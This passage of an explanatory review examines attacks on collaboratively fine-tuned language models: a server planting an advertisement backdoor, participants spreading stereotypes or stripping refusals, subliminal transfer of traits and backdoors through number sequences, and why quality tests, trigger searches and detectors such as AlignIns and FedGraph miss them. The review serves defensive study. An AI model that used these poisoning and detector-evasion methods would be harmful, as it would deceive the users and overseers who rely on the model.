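The server can easily plant the advertisement, but keeping the model good is harder because the server has to fine-tune it on some kind of text. The researchers first compared different kinds, using Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model that four participants had trained on medical questions. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the answers to ordinary questions from 0 to 10. The last row shows the method the researchers eventually developed.

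| Text used to plant the advertisement | Triggered answers with the advertisement | Rating of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | – | 7.69 |
| Medical questions and answers invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Text inferred from the participants' updates | 95% | 7.04–7.41 |

Invented text planted the advertisement but damaged the model badly enough for users to notice. Only text that resembled the participants' data did both jobs. The server does not have such text, but the updates contain clues to it. When a participant trains a weight matrix on a passage, the resulting change has the form

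G = Σₜ δₜ·zₜᵀ,

where zₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t and δₜ is an error signal. The update is thus built from the representations of the words in the participant's text. By checking which words in the vocabulary fit the update, the server can recover many of those that were used, though not their order. A hospital's update might point to the names of drugs and symptoms, for example.

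The server then has another language model write plausible questions and answers around the recovered words. These resemble the participants' data closely enough to keep the model's style and quality, though they do not reproduce any patient's notes. Some pair a request for a recommendation with an answer that names a particular clinic. The server fine-tunes the model on these examples just before releasing it.

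The researchers tested the method in three fields, using 10,000 training examples and 100 test questions for each dataset. The table gives the share of triggered questions that produced the advertisement. Ranges cover the results with two language models writing the text.

| Model and training | Medical, first dataset | Medical, second dataset | Mental health | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 95% | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |
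| Llama-3.1-8B, adapters | 93–95% | 90–100% | 93% | 88–92% |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 100% | 80–85% | 75% | 75–78% |
| Qwen3-8B, adapters | 100% | 92–95% | 92–100% | 76–82% |

Qwen3-8B, the 2025 model, was somewhat harder to manipulate in most of these tests. Using the participants' real data to plant the advertisement did not raise the success rate on that model, so poor guesses about the data do not explain the lower rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack still worked 84 to 92% of the time when users asked for a recommendation in their own words. It also worked when six participants held three different medical datasets.

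The adapter results are weak evidence of what would happen in a hospital project with small adapters. The main tests used ranks of 512 and 1,024, because the researchers had trouble training the joint model at rank 256 or below, but many projects use much lower ranks, such as 8 or 16. An adapter's rank limits both how much the server can see of the participants' words and how much new behaviour the adapter can hold. At rank 512, the success rate had already fallen to 72–75% with Llama-3.1-8B, although it remained at 92–95% with Qwen3-8B.

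### Why privacy protection is not enough against the server

Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, made almost no difference. The advertisement still appeared in 98 to 100% of triggered answers. The attack depends only on what kind of text the group as a whole is training on, which can be inferred from the sum without knowing which hospital treats which patients.

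Adding random noise to the updates made the model much worse and did not prevent the backdoor. The researchers used the most noise that still allowed stable training. The noise made the recovered words less reliable, but the rating of ordinary answers fell from 7.69 to 3.69 before any attack took place, and the advertisement still appeared in 95 to 100% of triggered answers.

Checks on the finished model were more useful. The server's last change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as the usual change between rounds, which every participant can measure by comparing the models from each round. Zhu and colleagues warn that this check would be weaker against a server that expected it. Participants could also train the final model a little further on their own data before using it, which cut the success rate from 95% to 8% in one test.

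The most direct remedy would be to prove that the released model is the average of the participants' updates. Participants could calculate the average themselves if they saw all the updates, but then each hospital would learn something about the others' data. Cryptographic protocols can check the sum without revealing its parts. Zhu and colleagues point to one called ELSA, but consider such protocols still resource-intensive for models with billions of weights.

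A dishonest server also has simpler options, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If it runs the finished service, it can add a hidden instruction to every conversation or tamper with the documents that the model consults. It can also edit the stored weights directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, without any knowledge of the participants' data. Proof of correct averaging would expose edited weights if participants ran the verified model on their own machines. The proof would not help a hospital that sends its questions to the server, because the hospital cannot see which model is answering or what instructions it has received.

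## How do biases and weakened safeguards spread without any trigger?

A backdoor produces an obviously strange answer on rare occasions. An untriggered bias affects ordinary conversations every day, but each answer looks acceptable.

Suppose two drugs suit a patient equally well, so a fair model would recommend each of them half the time. If a hospital's model recommends one of them 60% of the time, no single recommendation is wrong, and the bias can be detected only by counting many recommendations. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 190 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias, or about 2,200 if the model recommends the drug 53% of the time.

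A tester doesn't have to guess a secret word to find a bias that has no trigger. Anyone who thinks to compare the two drugs can measure the bias with ordinary questions. But it is hard to know what to compare, because a model can be biased about drugs, insurers, ethnic groups and many other subjects.

Weakened safeguards don't need a trigger either. If joint training makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, anyone who makes one may get an answer. But honest participants rarely make such requests, so they can use the model for months without noticing the change.

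### How one party's bias reaches the others

In 2023, Chang and Shokri trained small classifiers on census data across 51 parties. Parties whose own models were the most biased got a fairer model by joining the group, but those whose own models were the least biased usually ended up with a more biased one.

In each round, the least biased party's training narrowed the gap between men and women in predicted income, and averaging the parties' models then widened it again. The reverse happened for the most biased party. A few strongly biased parties could therefore raise the bias in all the other parties' models.

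The table gives the parties' average gap in favourable predictions, where zero would be perfectly even.

| Prediction and groups compared | Each party alone | Pooled data | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.217 |
| Income, racial groups | 0.321 | 0.307 | 0.322 |
| Age from photographs, men and women | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.238 |
| Public health coverage, racial groups | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
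| Employment, racial groups | 0.287 | 0.240 | 0.241 |

In the first three rows, joint training gave a more biased model than pooling the data would have. In the last two rows it did not, and the parties got a fairer model by training together than by training alone. The differences between pooled and joint training are small, and for the photographs the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

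Updates from biased parties made the classifier rely more on the sex or race column itself, mostly through a small share of its weights (about 6% in some experiments). Shrinking those weights cut the gap to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6%, while enlarging them raised the gap to 0.96. A language model has no such column and instead picks up a patient's sex or origin from names, pronouns and other clues in the text, so its biases are probably harder to locate and adjust.

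### Stereotypes in jointly fine-tuned language models

Zhao and colleagues, who studied social bias in federated fine-tuning, used two standard tests of stereotyping. CrowS-Pairs consists of about 1,500 pairs of sentences that are nearly identical except for the group they mention. One sentence might describe a woman as a bad driver, and the other a man. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotypical sentence more likely. StereoSet asks the model to fill a gap with a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical word or an unrelated one, and compares the probabilities of the first two. On both tests, a model with no preference scores 50, so the researchers reported the distance from that value:

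d = |score − 50|.

A distance of 20 on CrowS-Pairs typically means that the model prefers the stereotype in about 70% of pairs.

Three participants fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion weights from four families: Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, all released in 2023 or 2024. Participants with clean data had neutral requests and answers written by GPT-4. Participants with biased data had stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and similar subjects. Training lasted five rounds. With Llama 3 and plain federated averaging, the distances from 50 were:

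| Participants with biased data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 19.72 | 17.79 |
| None of the three | 18.24 | 17.62 |
| One | 21.06 | 19.14 |
| Two | 19.83 | 18.05 |
| All three | 20.29 | 18.55 |

Training on clean data made the model slightly less biased than it was at the start. When one of the three participants was biased, the model instead ended up slightly more biased than before training. These two results differ by 2.8 points on CrowS-Pairs, or roughly 40 sentence pairs if all pairs count equally.

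The researchers also tried two other ways of combining updates. FedProx adds a training penalty when a participant's model moves away from the shared model. In FedAdam, the server adjusts its steps using running averages of past updates. In all 12 combinations of model family and method, the shared model was more biased with one biased participant than with none, on both tests. The CrowS-Pairs difference ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 points. Compared with the original models, however, one biased participant added at most 2.1 points, and in one case almost nothing.

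The effect does not grow with the amount of biased data. Llama 3 was more biased with one biased participant than with two or three, and the same was true on CrowS-Pairs in ten of the 12 combinations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a mixture of biased and neutral data gives the model conflicting signals, which neutral examples do little to correct. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related argument that updates from participants with different biases can interfere with each other and leave the shared model more biased than any participant's own model. But Zhao and colleagues do not report scores for the participants' own models, so their results cannot confirm this.

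Chance may explain part of the pattern. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the tables do not show how much the runs differed. The gap between 19.83 for two biased participants and 20.29 for three could easily be noise. In a separate test with Phi-3, three of ten participants were biased, and only three of the ten took part in each round. The CrowS-Pairs distance was 16.71, slightly below the original model's 17.04, which also suggests a weak effect. The results therefore support the direction of the finding that a 33% share of biased data is enough to influence the shared model, but the measured influence is small.

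### Mixed data and the role of joint training

Biased examples can be concentrated in one participant's data or scattered across everyone's. The paper's text concludes that scattering is worse, raising bias scores by 5 to 7%, because a server has more trouble spotting a slight bias in every update than a strong one in a single update. The paper's tables show the opposite for FedAdam. Across four model families, two proportions of biased data and two tests, the scattered data gave the lower bias score in all 16 comparisons, by 0.06 to 1.56 points.

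The tables contain no such figures for the other two methods. The text gives them only for FedProx with Llama 3, where the scattered data scored 21.36 and the separated data 21.26. This evidence is too weak for a group of hospitals to use in deciding how to arrange its data. The explanation for the supposed effect is also doubtful, because it relies on biased updates being easier to spot, and none of the three methods looks for them.

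The experiments also bear on Chang and Shokri's concern that joint training might add bias that pooled training would not. In 14 of 16 comparisons, language models trained jointly with FedAdam were less biased on CrowS-Pairs than models fine-tuned by a single trainer with LoRA. With plain averaging, the jointly trained models were more biased in four of the eight comparisons the tables allow and less biased in the rest. Joint training seems to pass on the bias in the participants' data without reliably making it larger or smaller.

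### Giving biased participants less weight

Zhao and colleagues propose a defence called bias-aware model aggregation. Before each averaging step, the server runs the two stereotype tests on every participant's model and combines the results into one bias score:

bᵢ = α·(|CrowS-Pairs score − 50| + |StereoSet score − 50|),

where α is a constant. It then gives participant i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−λ·bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−λ·bⱼ),

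where a larger λ penalises bias more heavily. If two participants had a bias score of 19 and the third had 21.5, setting λ to 0.5 would give the first two weights of 44% each and the third 13%, instead of a third each. The server never sees anyone's data.

When one of the three participants was biased, the method lowered the distance from 50 in all 24 comparisons, by 0.80 to 2.63 points. For Llama 3 under plain averaging, the distance on CrowS-Pairs fell from 21.06 to 20.01, still slightly above the original model's 19.72.

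These gains are hard to interpret for three reasons. The server sets the weights using a quarter of CrowS-Pairs and the validation part of StereoSet, and the researchers evaluate the result on the same two tests without saying whether they left those sentences out. Even if they did, a better score on the remaining sentences would not show that the model treats people more fairly in conversation. Both tests also measure stereotypes about groups of people, so a participant whose data favoured one company's drugs could get a good bias score and keep its full weight.

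A score close to 50 can also mean that a model has become worse, because a model that chose between sentences at random would score about 50 and look unbiased. Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the models performed after reweighting, so some of the improvement in bias scores may have come from damage to the models.

The published update formula raises another question. It multiplies each participant's bias weight by its share of the data:

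θ_new = θ + Σᵢ wᵢ·(nᵢ/n)·(θᵢ − θ).

With three equally large participants, every nᵢ/n is one third and the bias weights add up to 1, so the combined factors add up to one third. A server that followed the formula literally would move the model only a third as far in each round as plain averaging does, and some of the reduction in bias would come from the model learning less. Learning less cannot explain all of the reduction, because FedAdam largely cancels such a change in scale and still gained 0.8 to 1.8 points on CrowS-Pairs.

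The defence also conflicts with privacy protection. The server has to test each participant's model separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

### Participants who weaken the model's refusals

Much larger effects occur when participants train on answers to dangerous requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with ten participants, three of them malicious, and a server that selected three participants per round. The seven honest participants trained on real conversations between people and chatbots, from one of two public collections. The malicious ones trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which came from a public dataset or another language model. The base model was Llama-2-7B, from 2023.

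The researchers then sent harmful requests to the shared model and used a separate safety model to judge its answers. The table gives the percentage judged safe. The fourth column shows the best result from six existing defences, including Krum, that select or reweight participants' updates.

| Honest data, source of harmful data | No malicious participants | Three malicious, plain averaging | Three malicious, best of six defences | After repair |
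|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, public dataset | 66% | 26% | 28% | 84% |
| WildChat, public dataset | 43% | 12% | 14% | 82% |
| LMSYS-Chat, generated | 66% | 11% | 17% | 83% |
| WildChat, generated | 43% | 6% | 10% | 73% |

Ratings of the damaged model's ordinary answers fell by at most 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, and in one of the four cases they did not fall. The attack was just as effective when the group grew to 50 or 100 participants and the malicious share stayed at 30%.

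Ye and colleagues argue that the defences fail because honest and malicious training are similar. An honest participant may train the model to answer a question about making a sandwich, and a malicious one to answer a question about making a bomb, but both train it to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look alike. In a further test with five datasets, two of them harmful, the updates did not separate into an honest group and a malicious one, and Krum gave two honest participants a weight of zero.

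The base Llama-2-7B model used in these experiments had no earlier training in refusing requests. It learned to refuse from the honest conversations, some of which contain refusals, so the malicious participants mainly prevented a safeguard from forming. The lack of earlier training may also explain why only 43% of answers were safe in the WildChat runs with no attacker. The attack result is a warning for any project that builds an assistant from a base model, but it does not measure how easily three participants could remove a safeguard that already works.

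To repair the finished model, the server briefly trained it on 1,000 examples that paired harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. In the runs shown in the table, another language model wrote these examples. Examples from existing datasets raised the share of safe answers in the first row only to 44%, compared with 73% when the damaged model wrote its own examples with a reminder that the harmful requests were unsafe. The server can make this repair without the participants' data and without knowing who was malicious, but it must know which safeguard to repair, and participants have to trust it. The repair also lowered the ratings of ordinary answers in the WildChat runs, from 4.75 without an attack to 4.33 and 4.13.

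*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) later attempted the task at which the six defences failed. It trains a probe, a small classifier, to recognise malicious participants from their adapter updates alone, and reports that this filters them out effectively. A learned probe can use patterns that a simple comparison of distances misses, but an attacker who knew about the probe might avoid those patterns.

### Weakened refusals without malice

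Private data can contain hateful or dangerous text that nobody put there to cause harm, such as emails between quarrelling employees or developers' discussions of insecure code. In *FedDetox* (April 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues examined what happens when participants unknowingly train on such material. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that already refused most harmful requests, across ten participants. They trained it on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer one answer in each pair.

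On a test that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the original model fully complied with 24% of the dangerous requests. After joint training on the contaminated data, it complied with 44%. Its compliance with the harmless requests also rose, from 93% to 97%, so ordinary users might have taken the change for an improvement. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell to 33.9%, compared with 45.8% after training on clean data alone.

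The remedy runs on each participant's device. A small classifier, trained to imitate a much larger safety model, flags dangerous requests in the local data. The participant then replaces the preferred answer to each flagged request with a refusal and marks the original answer as the one to avoid. This reduced compliance with dangerous requests to 25%. Deleting the flagged examples was less effective. On another set of harmful requests, the model complied with 11% before any training, 31% after training with no defence, 26% with deletion and 14% with replacement. Truthfulness recovered only partly, to 38.9%.

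The data in this experiment was much more contaminated than most honest participants' data is likely to be. Harmful examples made up 40% of it, and the researchers produced many of them by swapping the good and bad answers in a public safety dataset. A real email archive contains unpleasant messages, but it does not systematically label the harmful answer as the better one. The experiment shows that harmful data can weaken refusals whatever its owner intends, but not how often honest participants' data would do so.

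### Traits that the training text does not show

All these cases leave evidence in someone's data, where a reader could find the stereotypes and the bomb-making answers. In subliminal learning, however, a model acquires a trait from text unrelated to that trait.

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Number sequences also passed on a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with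 bad associations.

The effect depends on the two models having the same starting weights. Let both start from θ₀, and let the teacher's weights differ by a small change Δ, which includes its love of owls. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)·Δ, where J(x) records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

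δ = η·J(x)ᵀ·J(x)·Δ,

where η is a small step size. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's change gives

Δ·δ = η·‖J(x)·Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher and almost always moves it somewhat closer. This is true whatever x is. It can be a number sequence, as long as the teacher's change has altered its number sequences even slightly. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe it as covering a single small training step on any output of the teacher. The theorem does not guarantee that the student moves far enough for the trait to show.

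The argument does not apply to models with different starting weights, because their weights do not correspond. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a Qwen student learned about counting letters from the unrelated answers of a Qwen teacher that was good at it, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not.

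### Paraphrases that carry a preference

Number sequences are unusual training data, so in March 2026 Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary prose. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small 2025 model, to love a particular animal and had this teacher faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the original meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

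The new student named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, and the eagle 11.1 points more often. The increase was under three points for the elephant and the wolf, and was not statistically significant for the owl, the best-known example from Cloud and colleagues. Nobody can yet predict which traits will transfer.

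The researchers also had a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase hostile sentences about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. They found that the teacher had softened the hostility in only 0.3% of these paraphrases, too few to account for the rise. A hospital that inspected this text would conclude that it was either irrelevant to dolphins or biased against them.

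The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, with adapters of different ranks. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At rank 32, removing the prompt that the student had seen in training cut the figure from 50% to 13%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

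These findings suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to influence a model, but they are little reassurance for projects that exchange text, because such projects often train adapters at low or moderate rank and their participants may well use the same system prompt in training and afterwards. The title's claim is also too broad, since small image classifiers can learn from one another's outputs on random inputs without adapters, and the mathematical argument does not depend on adapters either.

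### A backdoor in number sequences

Dubiński and colleagues reported in October 2026 that subliminal learning can also pass on a backdoor. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. They then trained three students only on number sequences from the teachers, which contained no names and no French. When a request contained a woman's name, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students answered no other requests in French. Their individual rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, so the outcome depended a good deal on chance.

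In a second experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess attempted to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

The main backdoor result depended on training the students on the teacher's probabilities for several possible next numbers at each position, as well as the number it chose. With the chosen numbers alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French in at most 17% of triggered requests, and in 8.5% by the end of training. Participants who exchange probabilities are therefore more exposed than those who exchange ordinary written answers, who would probably need a great deal of text from one malicious source to acquire such a backdoor.

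### Subliminal learning among several participants

Collaborative fine-tuning usually meets the main condition for subliminal learning, because the participants start from the same model. If they exchange adapters, the weights carry a trait directly, without subliminal learning. Subliminal learning is most dangerous when they exchange answers, as in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments. A judge model that reads the answers would find nothing to flag. The check that rejects unlikely tokens would probably not help much either, because a trait can affect which of several likely tokens the teacher tends to choose.

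*Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) tests subliminal learning among several participants as a useful method, not as an attack. Three participants each trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to have a different preference, for cats, pasta or maple trees, and used it to generate 40,000 number sequences. A coordinator then trained a fresh copy of the model on all 120,000 sequences. For comparison, they also averaged the three participants' adapters in the usual way. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model named the preferred thing when asked.

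| Preference | Participant's own model | Averaged adapters | Trained on everyone's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 98.2 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Pasta | 96.1 | 85.3 | 95.0 |
| Maple trees | 98.3 | 82.4 | 93.8 |
| Average | 97.5 | 87.8 | 94.6 |

The coordinator's model acquired all three preferences almost completely, although the text it trained on contained only numbers. Skills transferred less completely. When ten participants trained a smaller model on school mathematics and exchanged number sequences, the coordinator's model solved 32% of test problems, compared with 10% before training and 59% for the participants' models.

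The figures for averaged adapters matter just as much for projects that exchange weights. In Fenoglio and colleagues' experiment, only one participant in three had any given preference, yet it survived ordinary averaging with little loss. With the same share of biased participants, stereotypes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments shifted by only a few points. The results probably differ because no other participant in the first experiment trained on anything that competed with the preference, while a stereotype test measures many diffuse associations that the original model already has. A drug maker trying to plant a preference for its own product would be closer to the first case if the other participants' data rarely compared that product with its rivals.

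All three participants cooperated, and each supplied a third of the text. Fenoglio and colleagues leave adversarial participants to future work, so it is unknown whether one malicious participant could pass a trait to honest participants through innocent-looking answers while the honest participants also trained on their own data and on one another's text.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

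Someone who suspects a hidden trait usually does not know what to test for. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues proposed a way to find the trait from the weights. They had one teacher with an unknown preference write datasets for several tasks, such as code, summaries and lists of minerals, and trained a separate adapter on each dataset. Each adapter learns the skill for its own task, but the trait should appear in all of them to about the same extent.

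Their method therefore looks for the direction in which the adapters agree most. It computes

û ∝ S⁻¹·Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average update and S records how much the updates vary in each direction. In a simple case with independent directions, this amounts to dividing each part of the average by its variance. Suppose four updates contain a trait of size 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and a skill of size 2, 6, 1 and 7. The average contains four times as much of the skill as of the trait. But the variances are 0.01 for the trait and 6.5 for the skill, so division gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

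In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten tasks, removing this direction from an adapter suppressed the animal preference and barely changed task performance. Strengthening it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An investigator could therefore discover the trait without first thinking to look for animals.

The method might help if ten hospitals had all trained on text from the same biased model, since the trait would be in every hospital's adapter. But the adapters would also share harmless habits, such as a common answer format, and the method always returns some direction, even when there is no harmful trait. If only one participant is malicious, its trait is missing from the honest participants' own updates, so comparing participants would not reveal it. An investigator would instead have to train a separate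 adapter on each of several varied sets of text from that participant. Egan and colleagues did not test backdoors, which may not appear consistently enough across tasks for the method to find them.

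## Why do quality checks, comparisons and model scanners miss it?

A hospital that receives a jointly trained model usually starts by measuring how well the model performs its intended task. A more cautious hospital might also try unusual prompts, compare the participants' updates, or run a backdoor scanner. Each of these checks catches some backdoors but relies on an assumption that often fails in collaborative fine-tuning.

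### Quality tests

Quality tests rely on tampered models making more mistakes on ordinary questions. In the 16-participant experiment, Biswas and colleagues measured the loss (lower is better) on ordinary requests that the models had not trained on. They compared a network with no defence to one whose honest participants knew who the attacker was and rejected all its adapters.

| Model and dataset | Loss while the backdoor spread | Loss with the attacker shut out |
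|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 1.236 | 1.239 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 1.372 | 1.365 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 1.375 | 1.386 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 1.486 | 1.485 |

On Alpaca, the networks with the backdoor scored slightly better. This is probably because 85% of the attacker's Alpaca examples were ordinary, so its adapter also carried useful training that the other participants lost when they excluded it. A hospital that chose between the two Alpaca models by loss would have picked the backdoored one.

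A few triggered questions in the test set would hardly change this. If a share q of the questions contains the trigger, the measured loss is

loss = (1 − q)·L_clean + q·L_triggered.

If one question in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor adds 5 to the loss on that question, the average loss rises by 0.0005, less than the smallest difference in the table.

### Guessing the trigger

A tester who suspects a trigger can insert random words into prompts and look for strange answers. Suppose the tester draws words from a list of V, puts k of them into each of N prompts, and m words on the list would set off the backdoor. The chance of hitting at least one of them is about

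P = 1 − (1 − m·k/V)^N.

If a tester adds random words from a list of 100,000 to 1,000 prompts, and only one word on the list is a working trigger, the chance of including it is 1% with one word per prompt and 18% with twenty. The tester could go through the whole list in 5,000 prompts of twenty words each, so a systematic search can find a trigger that is an ordinary word. But "BadMagic" is not on such a list, so the tester would have to guess strings of letters. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, and 1,000 prompts with twenty random strings each would have about a one in ten million chance of including "BadMagic".

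The tester also has to recognise the answer as strange. Even with the attacker excluded, models in the 16-participant experiment refused up to 1.7% of test requests, so 1,000 prompts might produce as many as 17 refusals unrelated to the trigger and perhaps one caused by it. In the first ten or so rounds, before the late rise in ASR, the model would usually have answered normally even if the prompt contained the trigger word.

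These calculations are too pessimistic if inputs other than the exact trigger also set off the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat a hostile phrase after a five-token trigger, then tried random subsets of those tokens. In a Google model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful answers from backdoored models. (Weaker safeguards may partly explain this, since attacks that unlock harmful answers often do so even without the trigger.) If 50 words on the tester's list worked, the chance of setting off the backdoor with one word per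 prompt would rise from 1% to 39%.

Random prompting is therefore worth trying against a crude backdoor. A clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the tester doesn't know how many words would have triggered one.

### Looking for the odd one out

Someone who can see several participants' updates can compare them without knowing any trigger. Krum and FreqFed, discussed above, are two such methods. AlignIns, which *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduced, compares the directions of updates. The server calculates two numbers for each update:

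- **Alignment** is the cosine of the angle between the update and the current joint model. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- **Sign agreement** concerns whether the update raises or lowers each weight. The server finds the majority's choice for every weight, then takes the 30% of weights that this update changes most and counts how often it sides with the majority.

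An update can be of ordinary size and still push many weights in unusual directions, so AlignIns can catch attackers that a cap on size would miss. For each of the two numbers, it calculates

score = |x − median| / standard deviation

and discards any update that scores above a limit, by default 1. It then shrinks the larger remaining updates to the median size and averages them all. According to its designers, AlignIns outperformed the best existing defences against several advanced attacks.

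AlignIns relies on honest updates roughly agreeing, but they may not when participants have different kinds of data. A children's hospital and a heart clinic train on different illnesses, drugs and doses, so the hospital's update changes weights that the clinic's does not, and AlignIns may reject the hospital's update.

Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns to a network without a server. Each participant compared its three neighbours' updates with its own and took the majority sign across all four.

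| Model and dataset | Malicious adapters rejected | Honest adapters rejected | Neighbours' ASR, no defence | Neighbours' ASR, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 75.0% | 37.3% | 48% | 23% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 92.1% | 34.3% | 53% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 96.8% | 35.0% | 63% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 96.3% | 35.7% | 60% | 0.2% |

AlignIns nearly eliminated the triggered refusals in three of the four settings, so the few malicious adapters it missed had little effect there. In the remaining setting, it failed badly in one of three runs, and one honest participant's model refused every triggered request. With AlignIns, participants also missed out on more than a third of one another's honest contributions in every setting, and their models had higher loss than under any other method tested.

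The many false alarms follow from the scoring rule. Let M be the distance from the median to the farthest value, and σ the standard deviation. Then

σ² = average of (x − mean)² ≤ average of (x − median)² ≤ M²,

because no other point has a smaller average squared distance to the values than their mean. M/σ is therefore never below 1, and with a limit of 1, AlignIns rejects somebody in almost every round. For instance, if three honest neighbours have sign agreements of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.043 and the third neighbour scores 1.9. If the values were 0.500, 0.502 and 0.510, the third would still score 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the differences.

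AlignIns still rejected many honest adapters when Biswas and colleagues recalculated the majority sign from all 16 updates, although no participant in the network could see all 16. It rejected 48% of honest adapters in the first round and 62 to 67% in the later rounds they examined. They used a recorded run with no defence, so many of the honest adapters in those later rounds already carried part of the backdoor. A limit above 1 would reject fewer honest participants but would probably admit more malicious ones.

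### Looking for too much agreement

Chen and colleagues' FedGraph takes the opposite approach and checks for suspiciously similar updates, because attackers who plant the same backdoor tend to send similar ones.

The server calculates the cosine between every pair of updates and links two participants if the cosine between their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each participant by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network. A clustering program searches for a group with similar numbers that includes more than half of the participants, and the server ignores everyone outside that group.

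In one example with ten participants, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three, and the six honest participants had no links. Their shared lack of links was enough to group the honest participants together. In another example, each of the six honest participants was linked to the other five. FedGraph separated the attackers in both examples, but a method that kept only the largest set of similar updates would have kept the attackers' updates in the first.

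The main detection test used Llama 2, negative sentiment and four attackers among ten participants. FedGraph rejected 95.5% of malicious updates and 2.3% of honest ones, averaged over five trigger designs. FreqFed rejected 23% of malicious updates and 52% of honest ones. With FedGraph, the ASR for negative sentiment fell to zero under every design, but some attacks that trained other misbehaviours still succeeded. The paper's summary gives the remaining ASR as consistently below 10%, but its tables show up to 18% for refusals and 21% for harmful answers. When the data were very uneven, FedGraph rejected 85% of malicious updates, but only 56% under one trigger design.

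The paper's measurements of ordinary quality are a reason for caution. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and a working model of this size usually scores around 10 or less on plain English. Chen and colleagues report 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with plain averaging. The second figure is worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and none of their models has a vocabulary that large. Either the measurement went wrong, or the attacks ruined the models and a simple quality test would have caught them.

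FedGraph also needs at least two attackers, because a lone attacker's update has no other malicious update to match. With one malicious participant in ten, it rejected only 30 to 40% of the malicious updates and wrongly rejected 8 to 14% of the honest ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a lone attacker achieves little anyway, with an average ASR of about 10% under plain averaging. This defence is fair in their setting, where each participant supplies a tenth of the average, but it does not apply to the 16-participant network, where a lone attacker had more weight and succeeded far more often.

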